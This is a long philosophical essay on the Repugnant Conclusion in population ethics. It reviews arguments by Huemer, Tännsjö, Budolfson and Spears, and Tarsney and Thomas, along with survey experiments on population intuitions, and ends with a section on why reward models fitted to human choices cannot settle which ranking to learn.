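Huemer tests the disagreement with an example small enough to imagine. Many people would prefer fifty years of ecstasy to any length of mild pleasure, but a single second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure. The second judgment counts against the view that even the briefest ecstasy is better than any amount of mild pleasure. It counts less against Parfit, who could say that only a whole life, or a large part of one, can be superior in this way.

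Even if all four biases are real, they do not show that Z is better. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) says that losing the intuition against Z does not give someone an intuition in its favour. The case for Z has to come from the arguments. But the biases may support those arguments indirectly. Parfit rejected mere addition for lives just above the neutral level, and if people tend to mistake such lives for bad ones, his judgment is also open to doubt.

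### Three further arguments from Huemer

Besides benign addition, Huemer uses the example of a couple with two children who are considering a third. The child's life would be well worth living, but having her would leave the parents slightly worse off. A friend says it would be better not to have the child, which seems reasonable. They have her anyway and call her Sally. Twenty years later, at dinner with the family, the friend says it would have been better if Sally had never been born. Almost everyone would find this unreasonable as well as offensive, yet the friend is making the same claim as before. Huemer trusts the later reaction and infers that a new good life can make up for a small loss to existing people.

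The later reaction could be biased too, since people at a dinner table side with someone who is sitting there. Sally's life is also a good one, so a supporter of critical levels can agree that she made the world better and still deny that a person at welfare level 1 would. Huemer accepts that a critical level would block the inference to Z and relies on his other objections to such levels.

Another argument trades intensity of welfare for duration, and then duration for number of people. Ten minutes at a welfare of 10 seem as good for a person as five minutes at 20. It also seems as good for two people to have five minutes each at 10 as for one person to have ten. So doubling the number of people while halving their average welfare makes things no worse. Seven such changes lead from ten people at 100 to 1,280 people at about 0.8. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that a century of ecstasy is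 better than any length of muzak and potatoes will reject the trade of intensity for duration, at least when it is repeated often enough.

The last argument is that good lives are good, and more of a good thing is better. Theory X′ denies that each additional life adds as much as the one before. Huemer replies that most things lose value as they accumulate because each addition brings less welfare, as when a hundred dollars does less for a millionaire than for a poor person, but that welfare itself cannot lose value in this way. He adds that if anthropologists found that humanity was older than they had thought, nobody would have less reason to prevent a nuclear war. This is a strong objection to theory X′, but it leaves open whether a life must be above some critical level to count as more of a good thing.

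### Could ordinary lives be close to neutral?

Tännsjö questions whether life in Z would be bad at all. He suggests that ordinary lives, with their ups and downs, may add up to only about +1, and that many may be worse than nothing. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made a similar suggestion earlier. If they are right, the enormous population of Z lives much as comfortable people in rich countries do now.

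Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, thinks the lives of people in a comfortable position could get much worse and still be worth living. Someone who loses an arm and has to give up golf and tennis may be a good deal worse off, but few would say that their life is no longer worth living. Tännsjö replies that members of a disabled people's organisation told him their lives were no worse once they had adapted. Petersen accepts that many people adapt, but he had taught philosophy to people with mental illnesses who said that their lives were significantly worse than before they became ill, and still worth living. These reports come from only a few people, and people may misjudge how well their lives go overall. Still, Tännsjö's suggestion requires nearly everyone in a comfortable position to have a life close to neutral, and such reports make that hard to believe.

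Arrhenius has an objection that applies even if Tännsjö is right about ordinary lives. Suppose everyone alive today is barely above neutral. In one future, the population grows much larger and welfare stays at that level. In the other, the population stays the same size and everyone's welfare becomes very high. Arrhenius thinks the second future is obviously better. Petersen is less sure, and compares it to choosing between having a child and giving his seventy-year-old father a drug that would make him very happy for another fifty years. His doubt may come partly from the drug, since many people are suspicious of happiness produced that way.

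Tännsjö also argues that if the Repugnant Conclusion were repugnant in itself, every instance of it would be. He imagines an A consisting of ten billion blue whales, each with a welfare of 1,000 from a long life of peaceful feeding. Z consists of many billions of ordinary people at 1, who spend a third of their lives asleep, a third depressed or anxious and a third quite happy. He doubts that anyone would be repelled by the claim that this Z is better. But a reader who prefers Z may not believe that a whale's life can be a thousand times better than a life in Z. The reader would then be disagreeing with Tännsjö's hedonism, and their preference would not show that large numbers of poor lives can outweigh excellent ones. Tännsjö also grants that the conclusion is false if there is even one A that no Z could be better than, so its opponents do not need every instance to be repugnant.

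### What else the total view implies

Arrhenius points out that anyone who accepts Z because its total is larger must also accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also contains terrible lives. Benign addition alone does not imply this, because nobody in Huemer's example has negative welfare. But Huemer also endorses the total view, and his argument that more is better makes it hard to accept Z while rejecting the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If the value of lives barely worth living has no upper limit, enough of them can outweigh any finite amount of suffering.

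The suspected biases explain less in this case. People may still fail to appreciate how many slightly good lives there are, but they don't need a special grasp of numbers to be horrified by a thousand people in agony.

Huemer could point to his speed limit example, which he takes from Norcross. Many people say that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death, yet few would support a drastically lower speed limit, even though it would save lives and the main loss would be convenience. So in practice they seem to let many small benefits outweigh a few terrible losses. The comparison is imperfect, because each driver accepts a small risk and shares in the convenience, whereas the people in agony get nothing from the existence of others who are slightly happy.

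Tännsjö responds that the terrible lives need not contain severe pain. If eighty years of a mildly unpleasant life add up to −1, then eight hundred years add up to −10, and a long enough life can be as far below neutral as one likes. He grants that the conclusion may seem repugnant if the people suffer terribly at every moment, and he attributes this to a special concern about intense suffering, which someone could respect by giving such suffering extra weight in the total. However, no finite extra weight avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion, even when the terrible lives are lives of torture. Tännsjö can accept this, but many people who could accept Z will not.

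### Repugnant additions on other views

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue that the rival rankings have equally repugnant implications. If so, the Repugnant Conclusion is a poor reason to choose one of them over the total view. Any real choice adds people to a population that already exists, but philosophers usually compare A with Z as if nobody else had ever lived. Budolfson and Spears therefore ask whether adding many lives barely worth living to some "base population" could be better than adding excellent lives to it.

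The average view can favour adding people at the neutral level over adding people with excellent lives. Suppose a thousand people are at −10. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, while adding a thousand people at 0, the neutral level, raises it to −5. The average view therefore favours adding the thousand neutral lives, whereas the total view favours adding the ten excellent ones.

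Budolfson and Spears prove that many other rankings imply repugnant additions. For each population, they consider the welfare level at which a population of the same size, with everyone at that level, would be equally good. On the average view, this level is the population's average welfare. On an egalitarian view, it is below the average if welfare is unequal. Their main condition, Convergence in Equivalence, requires this level to approach *u* as more and more people with welfare *u* join a population.

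Now take a base population so large and so badly off that adding the excellent lives would leave this level below that of a life barely worth living. Adding enough lives barely worth living instead would raise it almost to the level of those lives. The resulting population would be larger and, by the ranking's own measure, better off than the one with the excellent lives added, so the ranking must count it as better. Enough lives barely worth living can produce the same result even if some terrible lives are added with them, which gives a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

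The argument covers the total view, the average view and theory X′, as well as versions that favour equality or the worse off, but not every ranking in this literature. With a critical level of 10, adding people at 1 makes things worse no matter who else exists. Budolfson and Spears acknowledge that their condition applies to critical-level views only if "barely worth living" means just above the critical level. The argument also does not cover the critical range from 0 to 10, because that view never ranks adding people at 1 above adding people at 100.

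Maximin, GV and Carlson's ordered pairs violate Convergence in Equivalence. Budolfson and Spears reply that these rankings also have repugnant implications. Under Carlson's ranking, for example, one more minute of opera for a single person can outweigh a lifetime of severe intestinal pain for everybody else. So their claim that no plausible ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion depends partly on a proof and partly on a judgment that the exceptions are implausible.

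The argument also leaves in place a difference between the total and average views. On the total view, adding enough people at 1 is better than adding ten people at 100, whatever the base population is like. On the average view, whether it is better depends on the base population, which seems to be another case of the ancient Egyptians' welfare affecting whether we should have children today. This is a further objection to the average view, but it doesn't directly support the claim that Z is better than A.

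### The average view in a large world

The number of unaffected people affects how often the average view would favour such additions. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that when this background population is large enough, the average view ranks additions as critical-level utilitarianism does, with the critical level equal to the background population's average welfare.

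Suppose *N* people exist whatever happens, with average welfare *b*. Adding *n* people with average welfare *w* changes the overall average by

*n*(*w* − *b*) / (*N* + *n*)

If *N* is much larger than any of the possible additions, the denominator is nearly the same for all of them. The ranking then depends on *n*(*w* − *b*), which is the critical-level formula with *c* = *b*. If *b* is 0, this is the total view.

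Take the choice between adding ten people at 100 and adding 2,000 people at 1, with everyone in the background at 0:

| Background population | Average with ten people at 100 added | Average with 2,000 people at 1 added | Better on the average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | Ten at 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.667 | Ten at 100 |
| 1,980 | 0.503 | 0.503 | Equally good |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.167 | 2,000 at 1 |
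| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 2,000 at 1 |

Adding the ten excellent lives produces a much higher average than adding the 2,000 in an empty world, but a lower one once the background population exceeds 1,980. In the last row, the second average is almost twice the first, which is close to the ratio of total welfare, since the 2,000 have twice as much in total as the ten.

The result depends on how well off the background population is. If its average is 2, adding people at 1 always lowers the overall average, so adding the ten people at 100 is better however many others exist. If its average is −5, the results are worse than anything in the table. With ten thousand people at that level, adding 300 people at −1 is better than adding ten at 100.

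Theory X′ also comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism as the background population grows, although the critical level depends on the version of the theory. Several egalitarian rankings come to agree with views that add up everyone's welfare while giving extra weight to the worse off.

Whether this matters in practice depends on who counts as part of the background. About a hundred billion humans have ever lived. If other mammals count too, Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ of them have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Weighted for their shorter lives and fewer neurons, these animals are equivalent to about 23 trillion people. If everyone in the table is multiplied by a billion and the background's average welfare is 0, the average view prefers two trillion people at 1 to ten billion at 100 once the background exceeds 1.98 trillion. A background of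 23 trillion is well above that threshold, but if its average were 0.5, the threshold would rise to 396 trillion. Nobody knows the true average, though Tarsney and Thomas think it may be close to zero, and probably slightly negative, if most of the background consists of small animals with short lives.

A supporter of the average view could ignore the past and count only those whom a choice might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can make two people with the same values work against each other. Suppose one planner must create either a person at 0 who will die before a second planner acts, or a person at −1 who will still be alive then. The second planner then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the person at 0 has died, the second planner will choose the one person at 6, since 6 is a higher average than 5. For the first planner, who also counts the person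 at 0, the average will be 3. If the person at −1 is alive, the second planner will choose the three people at 5, and the average will be 3.5. So the first planner creates the person at −1, although both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome.

These results make the average view harder to recommend as a practical way to avoid Z. They do not show that Z is better than A, and they do not always favour the total view, because the background average could be well above neutral.

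Budolfson and Spears give a more ordinary example of agreement between the two views. If future people will be better off than past people, even the average view can favour a larger future population with lower welfare. Suppose 100 past people had a welfare level of 10. Adding 100 future people at 50 gives an overall average of 30, while adding 300 at 45 gives an average of about 36.

Huemer adds that the total view would rarely recommend anything like Z in practice. Suppose resources are limited, so that each person in a population of *n* billion can have a welfare of 100 − *n*. At 99 billion people, everyone is at 1 and the total is 99 billion. The largest total is 2,500 billion, with 50 billion people at 50. Huemer's point makes the total view less alarming as a guide to policy, but it does not answer the objection to what the view implies about Z itself.

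### The joint statement of 2021

A joint statement in the journal *Utilitas* draws on several of these arguments. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, are 29 authors in all, including Tännsjö, Ng, Broome, Greaves, Tarsney, Budolfson and Spears. They agree on three points:

- A ranking can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
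- The fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense.
- Other properties of a ranking matter too, and may turn out to be decisive.

"What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?" does not claim that the conclusion is true, endorse the total view or any other ranking, or take a position on population policy. It also leaves open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a ranking's favour and whether the conclusion is well defined.

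Their reasons differ, and some reject arguments that others accept. Some distrust the intuition against Z or read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others think that the notion of a life worth living is unclear until one has chosen a ranking, so the conclusion may be too ill-defined to assess. These reasons cannot all be right, because a theorem cannot establish a claim that is too ill-defined to assess. Still, their variety shows that a person can reject any one of the arguments and continue to doubt that every acceptable ranking must avoid Z.

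Everyone who signed the statement agreed with it, so it does not show how many experts disagree, and Arrhenius, Temkin and Carlson are not among the signatories. It does show that many people who know the arguments well do not treat avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as a requirement, as much of the earlier literature had. Zuber and colleagues note that Parfit, in a 2017 paper, called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible, though they add that he might never have accepted their three points.

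Without that requirement, the 2000 theorem no longer rules out every ranking, because the total view meets the other five conditions. The 2011 theorem still rules out every ranking, because it relies on a condition close to a ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the statement does not mention.

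## What survey experiments find

Both sides of the dispute over Z make claims about what most people believe. Parfit thought most people could not honestly say that it would have been better if the extra people in A+ had never lived. Huemer thinks people recoil from Z partly because they misjudge large numbers. Surveys can check such claims, but hardly anyone had run one before *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reported nine online experiments with Americans. The paper gives the number of participants as 5,776, but the samples it describes add up to 4,776 people recruited and 4,191 analysed. Most of its effect sizes are given as Cohen's *d*, which usually measures how many standard deviations the average answer lies from the middle of the scale. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

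### Adding one happy or unhappy person

Many philosophers think that if a possible child's life would be bad, that is a reason not to have the child, but that if it would be good, that is no reason to have the child. Jeff McMahan, who named this view the Asymmetry, wrote that it agrees with common sense. To test this claim, Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, described a couple who have two children and are deciding whether to conceive a third. Participants said whether certain facts would count morally for having the child, against it, or neither way. The facts included that the child's life would be especially happy, and that it would be full of suffering and not worth living.

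| Which facts count | First sample (232 people) | Second sample (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the bad life | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the good life | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

Only about one person in seven gave the answers that the Asymmetry predicts. In a further experiment, each of 426 participants learned that the child's life would be at a randomly chosen step of a ladder from 0 to 10. With each extra step, the share who counted this in the child's favour rose by about five percentage points. The share kept rising among good lives, so participants were not just treating "good" as "not bad".

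Caviola and colleagues asked about outcomes instead of reasons. They told 157 people to imagine a million people at level 0 on a scale from −100 to +100, and then to imagine one more person. Answers ran from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average was 5.06 for adding someone at +100 (*d* = 1.07) and 3.08 for adding someone at −100 (*d* = 0.75). The researchers had expected the unhappy person to matter more, but the difference was not significant. With another 369 people, they varied the size of the existing world:

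| Existing world | Adding a person at +100 | Adding a person at −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion people at 0 | 4.74 | 3.14 |

Fewer than 2% of these participants said that the question made no sense to them or that they did not know the answer.

So most people do not seem to hold the intuition of neutrality, at least when they consider one extremely happy person. But these answers do not favour the total view over the average view, because everyone else in the populated worlds is at 0, so adding a person at +100 raises both the total and the average. The stronger reaction to the empty world fits Hurka's suggestion that an extra life matters more when there are few people.

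A commenter on the researchers' forum post, *The psychology of population ethics*, doubted that participants were thinking only about the new person, because in the commenter's experience people find it very hard to ignore the effects on parents and society. Spears had tested this for his own question with another 264 participants. He told half of them that everyone else would be just as well off whether or not the couple had the baby, and this made almost no difference to the answers. The result suggests that side effects had little influence on answers about a single couple, but it does not show that people can ignore them when they imagine billions of extra people.

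Answers may also depend on which other options people have in mind. Reinstein summarised two reviews of the Caviola paper for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in the finding about neutrality. He suspects that people might lean more towards the Asymmetry when it would let them avoid a repugnant conclusion. Someone could easily approve of adding one happy person, then hesitate on seeing that repeated additions could lead to such a conclusion. Bruers proposed a survey that adds a third population to the choice and tells participants about these implications.

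### How many happy people make up for unhappy ones

In three of the nine experiments, participants judged what percentage of people in a world must be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. In the first, which had 474 participants, the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people felt as if they were being tortured. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants who were asked instead about the share of happy time within each life gave an average of 75%.

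Torture may simply be more intense than falling in love, so the second experiment introduced the scale from −100 to +100. Its 356 participants read that +1 and −1 were very mild happiness and unhappiness. If the "mildly" happy and unhappy people are at those levels, one can compare the answers with the total view:

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Share needed on the total view |
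|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | just over 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | just over 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | just under 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | just over 50% |

The second row is hard to reconcile with the idea that people give suffering extra weight. In a world with 82 people at +1 and 18 at −100, the suffering outweighs the happiness by about 22 to one, yet the average participant would call this world good. In the third row, participants asked for far more happy people than the total view requires. They seem to have paid much more attention to the number of happy people than to how happy those people were.

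The third experiment gives better evidence. Its 278 participants were told that the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and the few who did not accept this were excluded. The average answer was still 62% (*d* = 0.93). But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said either 50% or 51%. The average therefore combines a large group who weigh happiness and suffering equally with others who want a wider margin. The second, anonymous Unjournal reviewer objects to reporting such averages as what "people believe", since they may not be anyone's view.

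Bruers offers another explanation for the wider margin. Participants had to say when a world becomes positive. If researchers asked when it becomes negative, people might want a clear majority of unhappy people before calling it negative. In that case the results would reflect caution about calling a world good or bad, and would not show that people give suffering more weight than happiness.

Asking about actions instead of outcomes has a much larger effect. In a pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people considered a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All refused to press it, and all but one said that no number of people enjoying the pleasure would be enough. Caviola and colleagues found in preliminary work that people demanded more happiness before they would press a button to create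 a world. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, gives the average ratio as about 100 happy people to one unhappy person. The button is a poor test of how people rank outcomes, because a person can think that a world would be good and still be unwilling to create the people who would suffer in it.

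### Larger totals and higher averages

In Spears (2017), *Making people happy or making happy people?*, participants chose between smaller populations with higher average incomes and larger ones with lower average incomes. Increasing either a population's size or its average income made participants more likely to choose it. Income is only a rough guide to welfare, and nobody knows how happy participants assumed people at each income were.

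In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, participants ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. The larger population was better according to 46% of participants when the lives were excellent, and 35% when they were good. When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. Only 12% were indifferent to size throughout, as the average view requires. Some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, so they may not have accepted that other things were equal.

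Caviola and colleagues tried harder to rule this out. They asked 789 people to choose between two civilisations with equally happy or equally unhappy inhabitants, one ten times the size of the other. The instructions gave both civilisations several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. Everyone also compared civilisations whose inhabitants had neutral lives. On this scale, 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilisation and 7 is a strong preference for the larger one:

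| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Across the three comparisons, participants preferred more happy people (*d* = 0.23) and, much more strongly, fewer unhappy people (*d* = 0.91). This is incompatible with a strict average view. But they slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, which is incompatible with the total view. The row for neutral lives falls nearly as much as the row for happy lives, although neutral lives add nothing to the total. Participants apparently disliked very large populations for some reason other than total welfare, and several still mentioned crowding in their comments.

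The next experiment kept total welfare the same in both populations. Its 825 participants chose between, for example, 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40. They strongly preferred the smaller, happier population, with an average answer of 2.28 out of 7 (*d* = 1.21). When the people were unhappy, at −60 and −40, participants preferred the larger population, whose members suffered less.

Fewer than half of these participants recognised that the two totals were equal. When asked to calculate one of the totals, only 35% of those considering happy populations and 26% of those considering unhappy ones got it right. The preference was the same among people who answered all these questions correctly, so poor arithmetic alone does not explain it.

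A further 461 people faced choices in which the total and average conflicted. One population always had 1,000 people at +100. The instructions told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard. These are the averages for happy populations, where a lower number favours the 1,000 people at +100:

| Alternative population | First reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
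| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants accepted a small drop in average welfare in return for many more people, but not a drop from 100 to 50. Caviola and colleagues infer that people would also reject the Repugnant Conclusion, though they did not test this. The inference is reasonable, since someone who prefers 1,000 people at welfare level 100 to a billion at 50 is unlikely to prefer a huge population at 1.

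Whether participants would reject it for Parfit's reason is less clear. Increasing the size of the alternative from 100,000 to a billion raised the average answer by less than 0.3. Participants might have believed that no number of such lives could be enough, or, as Huemer suspects, they might picture all large numbers in much the same way. Participants who compared unhappy populations responded more to the same increase. This suggests that people do not ignore large numbers altogether, although a dislike of huge populations could also explain the difference.

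Some people also misread the scale. Of the 622 people recruited for this experiment, 159 failed to say that level 0 feels neither good nor bad, and 96 of those 159 thought it meant extreme unhappiness. Someone who reads the scale that way may take 50 as the neutral level, and then even a supporter of the total view would prefer the 1,000 people at 100. Caviola and colleagues excluded these participants, but found the same pattern when they included them. The equal-totals experiment does not seem to have included such a check.

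Even people who read the scale correctly may disagree about how far apart its levels are. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (2026) points out that self-reported life satisfaction has no natural unit, so a rise from 6 to 7 may not be worth the same to everyone. The experiments specify the scale's end points and neutral level, but participants must imagine the levels in between.

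### A compared with A+

The last experiment comes closest to Parfit's paradox. Its 482 participants compared a population of 1,000 people at +100 with a population of 1,000 people at +100 and another 1,000 at a lower positive level. To remove worries about inequality, the instructions said that the two groups lived too far apart ever to meet, much as Parfit separated his groups with an ocean. Other participants compared unhappy populations. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the population with the better average is much better) to 7 (the population with the better total is much better).

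| Original group | Extra group | First reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 100 | 1,000 at 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| 1,000 at 100 | 1,000 at 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| 1,000 at 100 | 1,000 at 90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| 1,000 at −100 | 1,000 at −10 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 at −100 | 1,000 at −50 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| 1,000 at −100 | 1,000 at −90 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

The second row is the earlier example of A and A+ with a hundred times as many people. Participants who followed their first reaction thought that A+ was worse, which Parfit thought most people could not honestly say. Those who reflected had no significant preference. When the extra people had a welfare level of 10, both groups preferred A, much as Parfit rejected mere addition for lives barely above neutral.

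More disturbingly, the last three rows show that participants preferred a world with an extra thousand people in misery, even at a welfare level of −90, because those people raised the average. Caviola and colleagues compare this to the Sadistic Conclusion, but participants did not have to choose between adding unhappy people and adding happy ones. The result matches a different defect of the average view, which implies that adding people with negative welfare can improve a miserable world.

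Few participants seem to accept as a principle that a population with a better average is better. When asked in general terms, they said it was bad to add unhappy people who were less unhappy than average (3.31, where 4 is neutral), and good to add happy people who were less happy than average (4.85). About a third of those who judged unhappy populations contradicted themselves, favouring the better average in the examples but the better total in the general question.

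One explanation is that participants did not think of the examples as additions. They read about two possible civilisations, only one of which could exist, and were not told that the first thousand people were the same in both. Caviola and colleagues also suggest that people replace the question about a population with an easier one about a single life. A life spent half at −100 and half at −90 is better than a life spent entirely at −100. The similar percentages for populations and individual lives in the first and third experiments support this suggestion, which resembles Huemer's suspicion that people compare A with Z by asking which they would rather live in.

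Instructing participants to reflect moved their answers slightly towards the total view. The instruction explained about 2% of the variation in answers in each of the two experiments that used it. For A and A+, the effect was significant with happy populations (*d* = 0.30) but not with unhappy ones. The size of the effect may also depend on how the numbers are presented. When everyone in a population has the same welfare, participants can read the average directly but have to multiply to get the total. Caviola and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that reflection always favours the total view.

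None of these studies asked the same people to compare A, A+ and B. The experiment with 100,000 people at 90 or 70 resembles the comparison of A with B, but it used different participants, and no experiment compared A+ with B. Averages from separate groups cannot show whether individuals hold all three of Parfit's judgments. Suppose a third of people rank the populations in the order A, B, A+, another third in the order B, A+, A, and the rest in the order A+, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to A+, and two thirds prefer A+ to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, although every individual's ranking is transitive. Only a survey that gives each participant all three comparisons could show how many people hold all three judgments.

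### Which judgments people give up

Philosophers usually respond to such conflicts by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this method as dominant in moral philosophy. *Concrete Over Abstract* (Schoenegger and Grodeck 2022) tested how ordinary people use it. Participants chose which principles of population ethics to endorse and judged specific cases. If a principle conflicted with a judgment, they could revoke the principle, revise the judgment, or leave the conflict unresolved. The published sample is 543 people, but another description of the experiment, *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour* (2022), gives 600.

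Participants were significantly more likely to give up the principle than to change their judgment about the case. They were also less likely to endorse two versions of utilitarianism if they had seen the cases first.

In the Caviola experiments, people told to think hard moved towards the total view. When Schoenegger and Grodeck pointed out a conflict between participants' answers, participants mostly kept their judgments about cases. In the Caviola experiments, such judgments were often closer to the average view. Thinking longer about one question may well lead a person to a different ranking than resolving a contradiction between two answers would, so it is harder to say what people would believe on reflection.

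Later research has not resolved this. Reinstein searched for studies that followed up the Caviola experiments and found none.

### Surveys as evidence about the correct ranking

These surveys are most directly useful for checking what philosophers say about common opinion. Spears's results count against the argument that the Asymmetry is right because nearly everyone finds it obvious. The answers about unhappy populations count against the claim that the average view is too strange for anyone to believe, because many people judge particular cases as though that view were true.

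It is harder to infer from people's agreement with a ranking that the ranking is correct. Spears accepts that this inference requires a further moral premise, and considers one from the psychologist Joshua Greene. Greene argues that we should trust quick moral reactions less in situations where evolution, culture and personal experience have given us little practice. Choosing between possible populations is such a situation. In Spears's first sample, 80% of participants said that both facts counted if the question about the bad life came first, compared with 68% if the question about the good life came first. The order mainly affected the answers of people who did badly on three mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Spears takes this as a sign that some people feel drawn to the Asymmetry and drop it when they think more carefully. But when he had half the participants in a later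 experiment do the puzzles first, the effect on their answers about good lives was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). Even if Greene is right about quick reactions, people also have little practice in thinking carefully about populations.

*Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* (Baderin 2017) defends a more modest role for surveys, as a source of judgments about cases from ordinary people, who, unlike philosophers, have no theory to protect. That is an advantage in population ethics, where many of the people judging Z have spent years defending a ranking. But the answers are useful only if they are judgments about the populations being compared. The anonymous Unjournal reviewer notes that participants had no experience of choosing between populations and may have been reporting what seemed appropriate to say. Requiring participants to accept the happiness scale makes their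 answers easier to interpret, but it excludes people who may have had good reasons to reject it.

Even if every survey participant accepted all five conditions of the 2011 impossibility theorem, at least one of the conditions would still be false. A survey could show which condition people give up first once they understand the proof. This would matter to anyone who thinks the best ranking is the one that requires us to give up the fewest firm convictions, but not to someone who, like Huemer, thinks some of those convictions are biased.

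## Why human choices do not tell a machine which ranking to learn

Philosophers can use people's judgments about populations as evidence about ethics, and AI developers use similar judgments as training data. In value learning, developers use people's choices or judgments to infer what objective an AI system should pursue. This approach appeals to them because nobody can write down everything people care about. It might also seem to make the impossibility theorems irrelevant in practice, since a machine could learn whatever ranking people use when they choose between populations.

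*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method for training chatbots on human choices. People compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, so that the preferred answers tend to score higher. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour.

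### Choices that leave the number of people fixed

Suppose that populations G and H each have *n* people, with average welfare *g* and *h*. The four formulas described earlier give these differences in value:

| Ranking | Value of G minus value of H |
|---|---|
| Total view | *n*(*g* − *h*) |
| Average view | *g* − *h* |
| Theory X′ | *f*(*n*)(*g* − *h*) |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | *n*(*g* − *c*) − *n*(*h* − *c*) = *n*(*g* − *h*) |

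Since *n* and *f*(*n*) are positive, every difference in the table has the same sign as *g* − *h*. All four rankings therefore put G and H in the same order, and even a million choices between populations of equal size would fit all four rankings equally well. Such choices can still rule out some other rankings. For example, someone who thinks two people at 10 are better than one at 13 and one at 6 is not using GV.

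The strength of people's preferences is ambiguous evidence of which ranking they hold. On the total view, a one-unit difference in average welfare matters more when more people are involved, so people who hold that view might choose more consistently when the populations are large. But they might also do so because they take questions about large populations more seriously. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the strength of a preference as the difference in value multiplied by the attention people give it, and proves that choice frequencies alone cannot separate the two. When the populations being compared are the same size, even a perfect measure of strength could not distinguish the total view from critical-level utilitarianism, because the critical level cancels out.

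Choices that change the number of people are more informative. Suppose ten people live at 100 and one more person could join them:

| Welfare of the extra person | Total view | Average view | Theory X′ (*k* = 0.9) | Critical level of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | better | worse | worse | worse |
| 30 | better | worse | worse | better |
| 50 | better | worse | better | better |

Three answers are enough to tell these four rankings apart, but not to identify the right one among all possible rankings. Any critical level between 5 and 30 would give the same answers as a level of 10. A critical level of 44 would give the same answers as theory X′, so telling those two apart would require questions about other existing populations.

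Most of the data that developers collect records preferences such as which of two explanations of a tax form is better, not choices about how many people will live. Couples deciding whether to have a child do make such a choice, but they also consider their health, their money and the children they already have. What they decide to do also need not match their view of which outcome is better, so even a perfect record of their decisions would be weak evidence of how they rank populations. Developers would have to ask hypothetical questions instead, and people's answers to those may not fit any ranking.

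### A cycle recorded as indifference

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option X a score *r*(X) and assumes that

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(X) − *r*(Y))))

When two options have equal scores, people choose each half the time. If X's score is about 1.39 higher than Y's, people choose X 80% of the time.

Suppose people compare A, B and A+ as answers to the question "Which population would be best?" In this invented example, they compare each pair 100 times and prefer A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A, each by 80 to 20. In this version of A+, the original people are slightly better off than in A.

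To reproduce these answers, A's score would have to be 1.39 higher than B's, B's 1.39 higher than A+'s, and A+'s 1.39 higher than A's. No three numbers can do this, because the three differences always add up to zero, and here they would have to add up to about 4.16. Xing states the general rule that Bradley-Terry scores can match people's answers exactly only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

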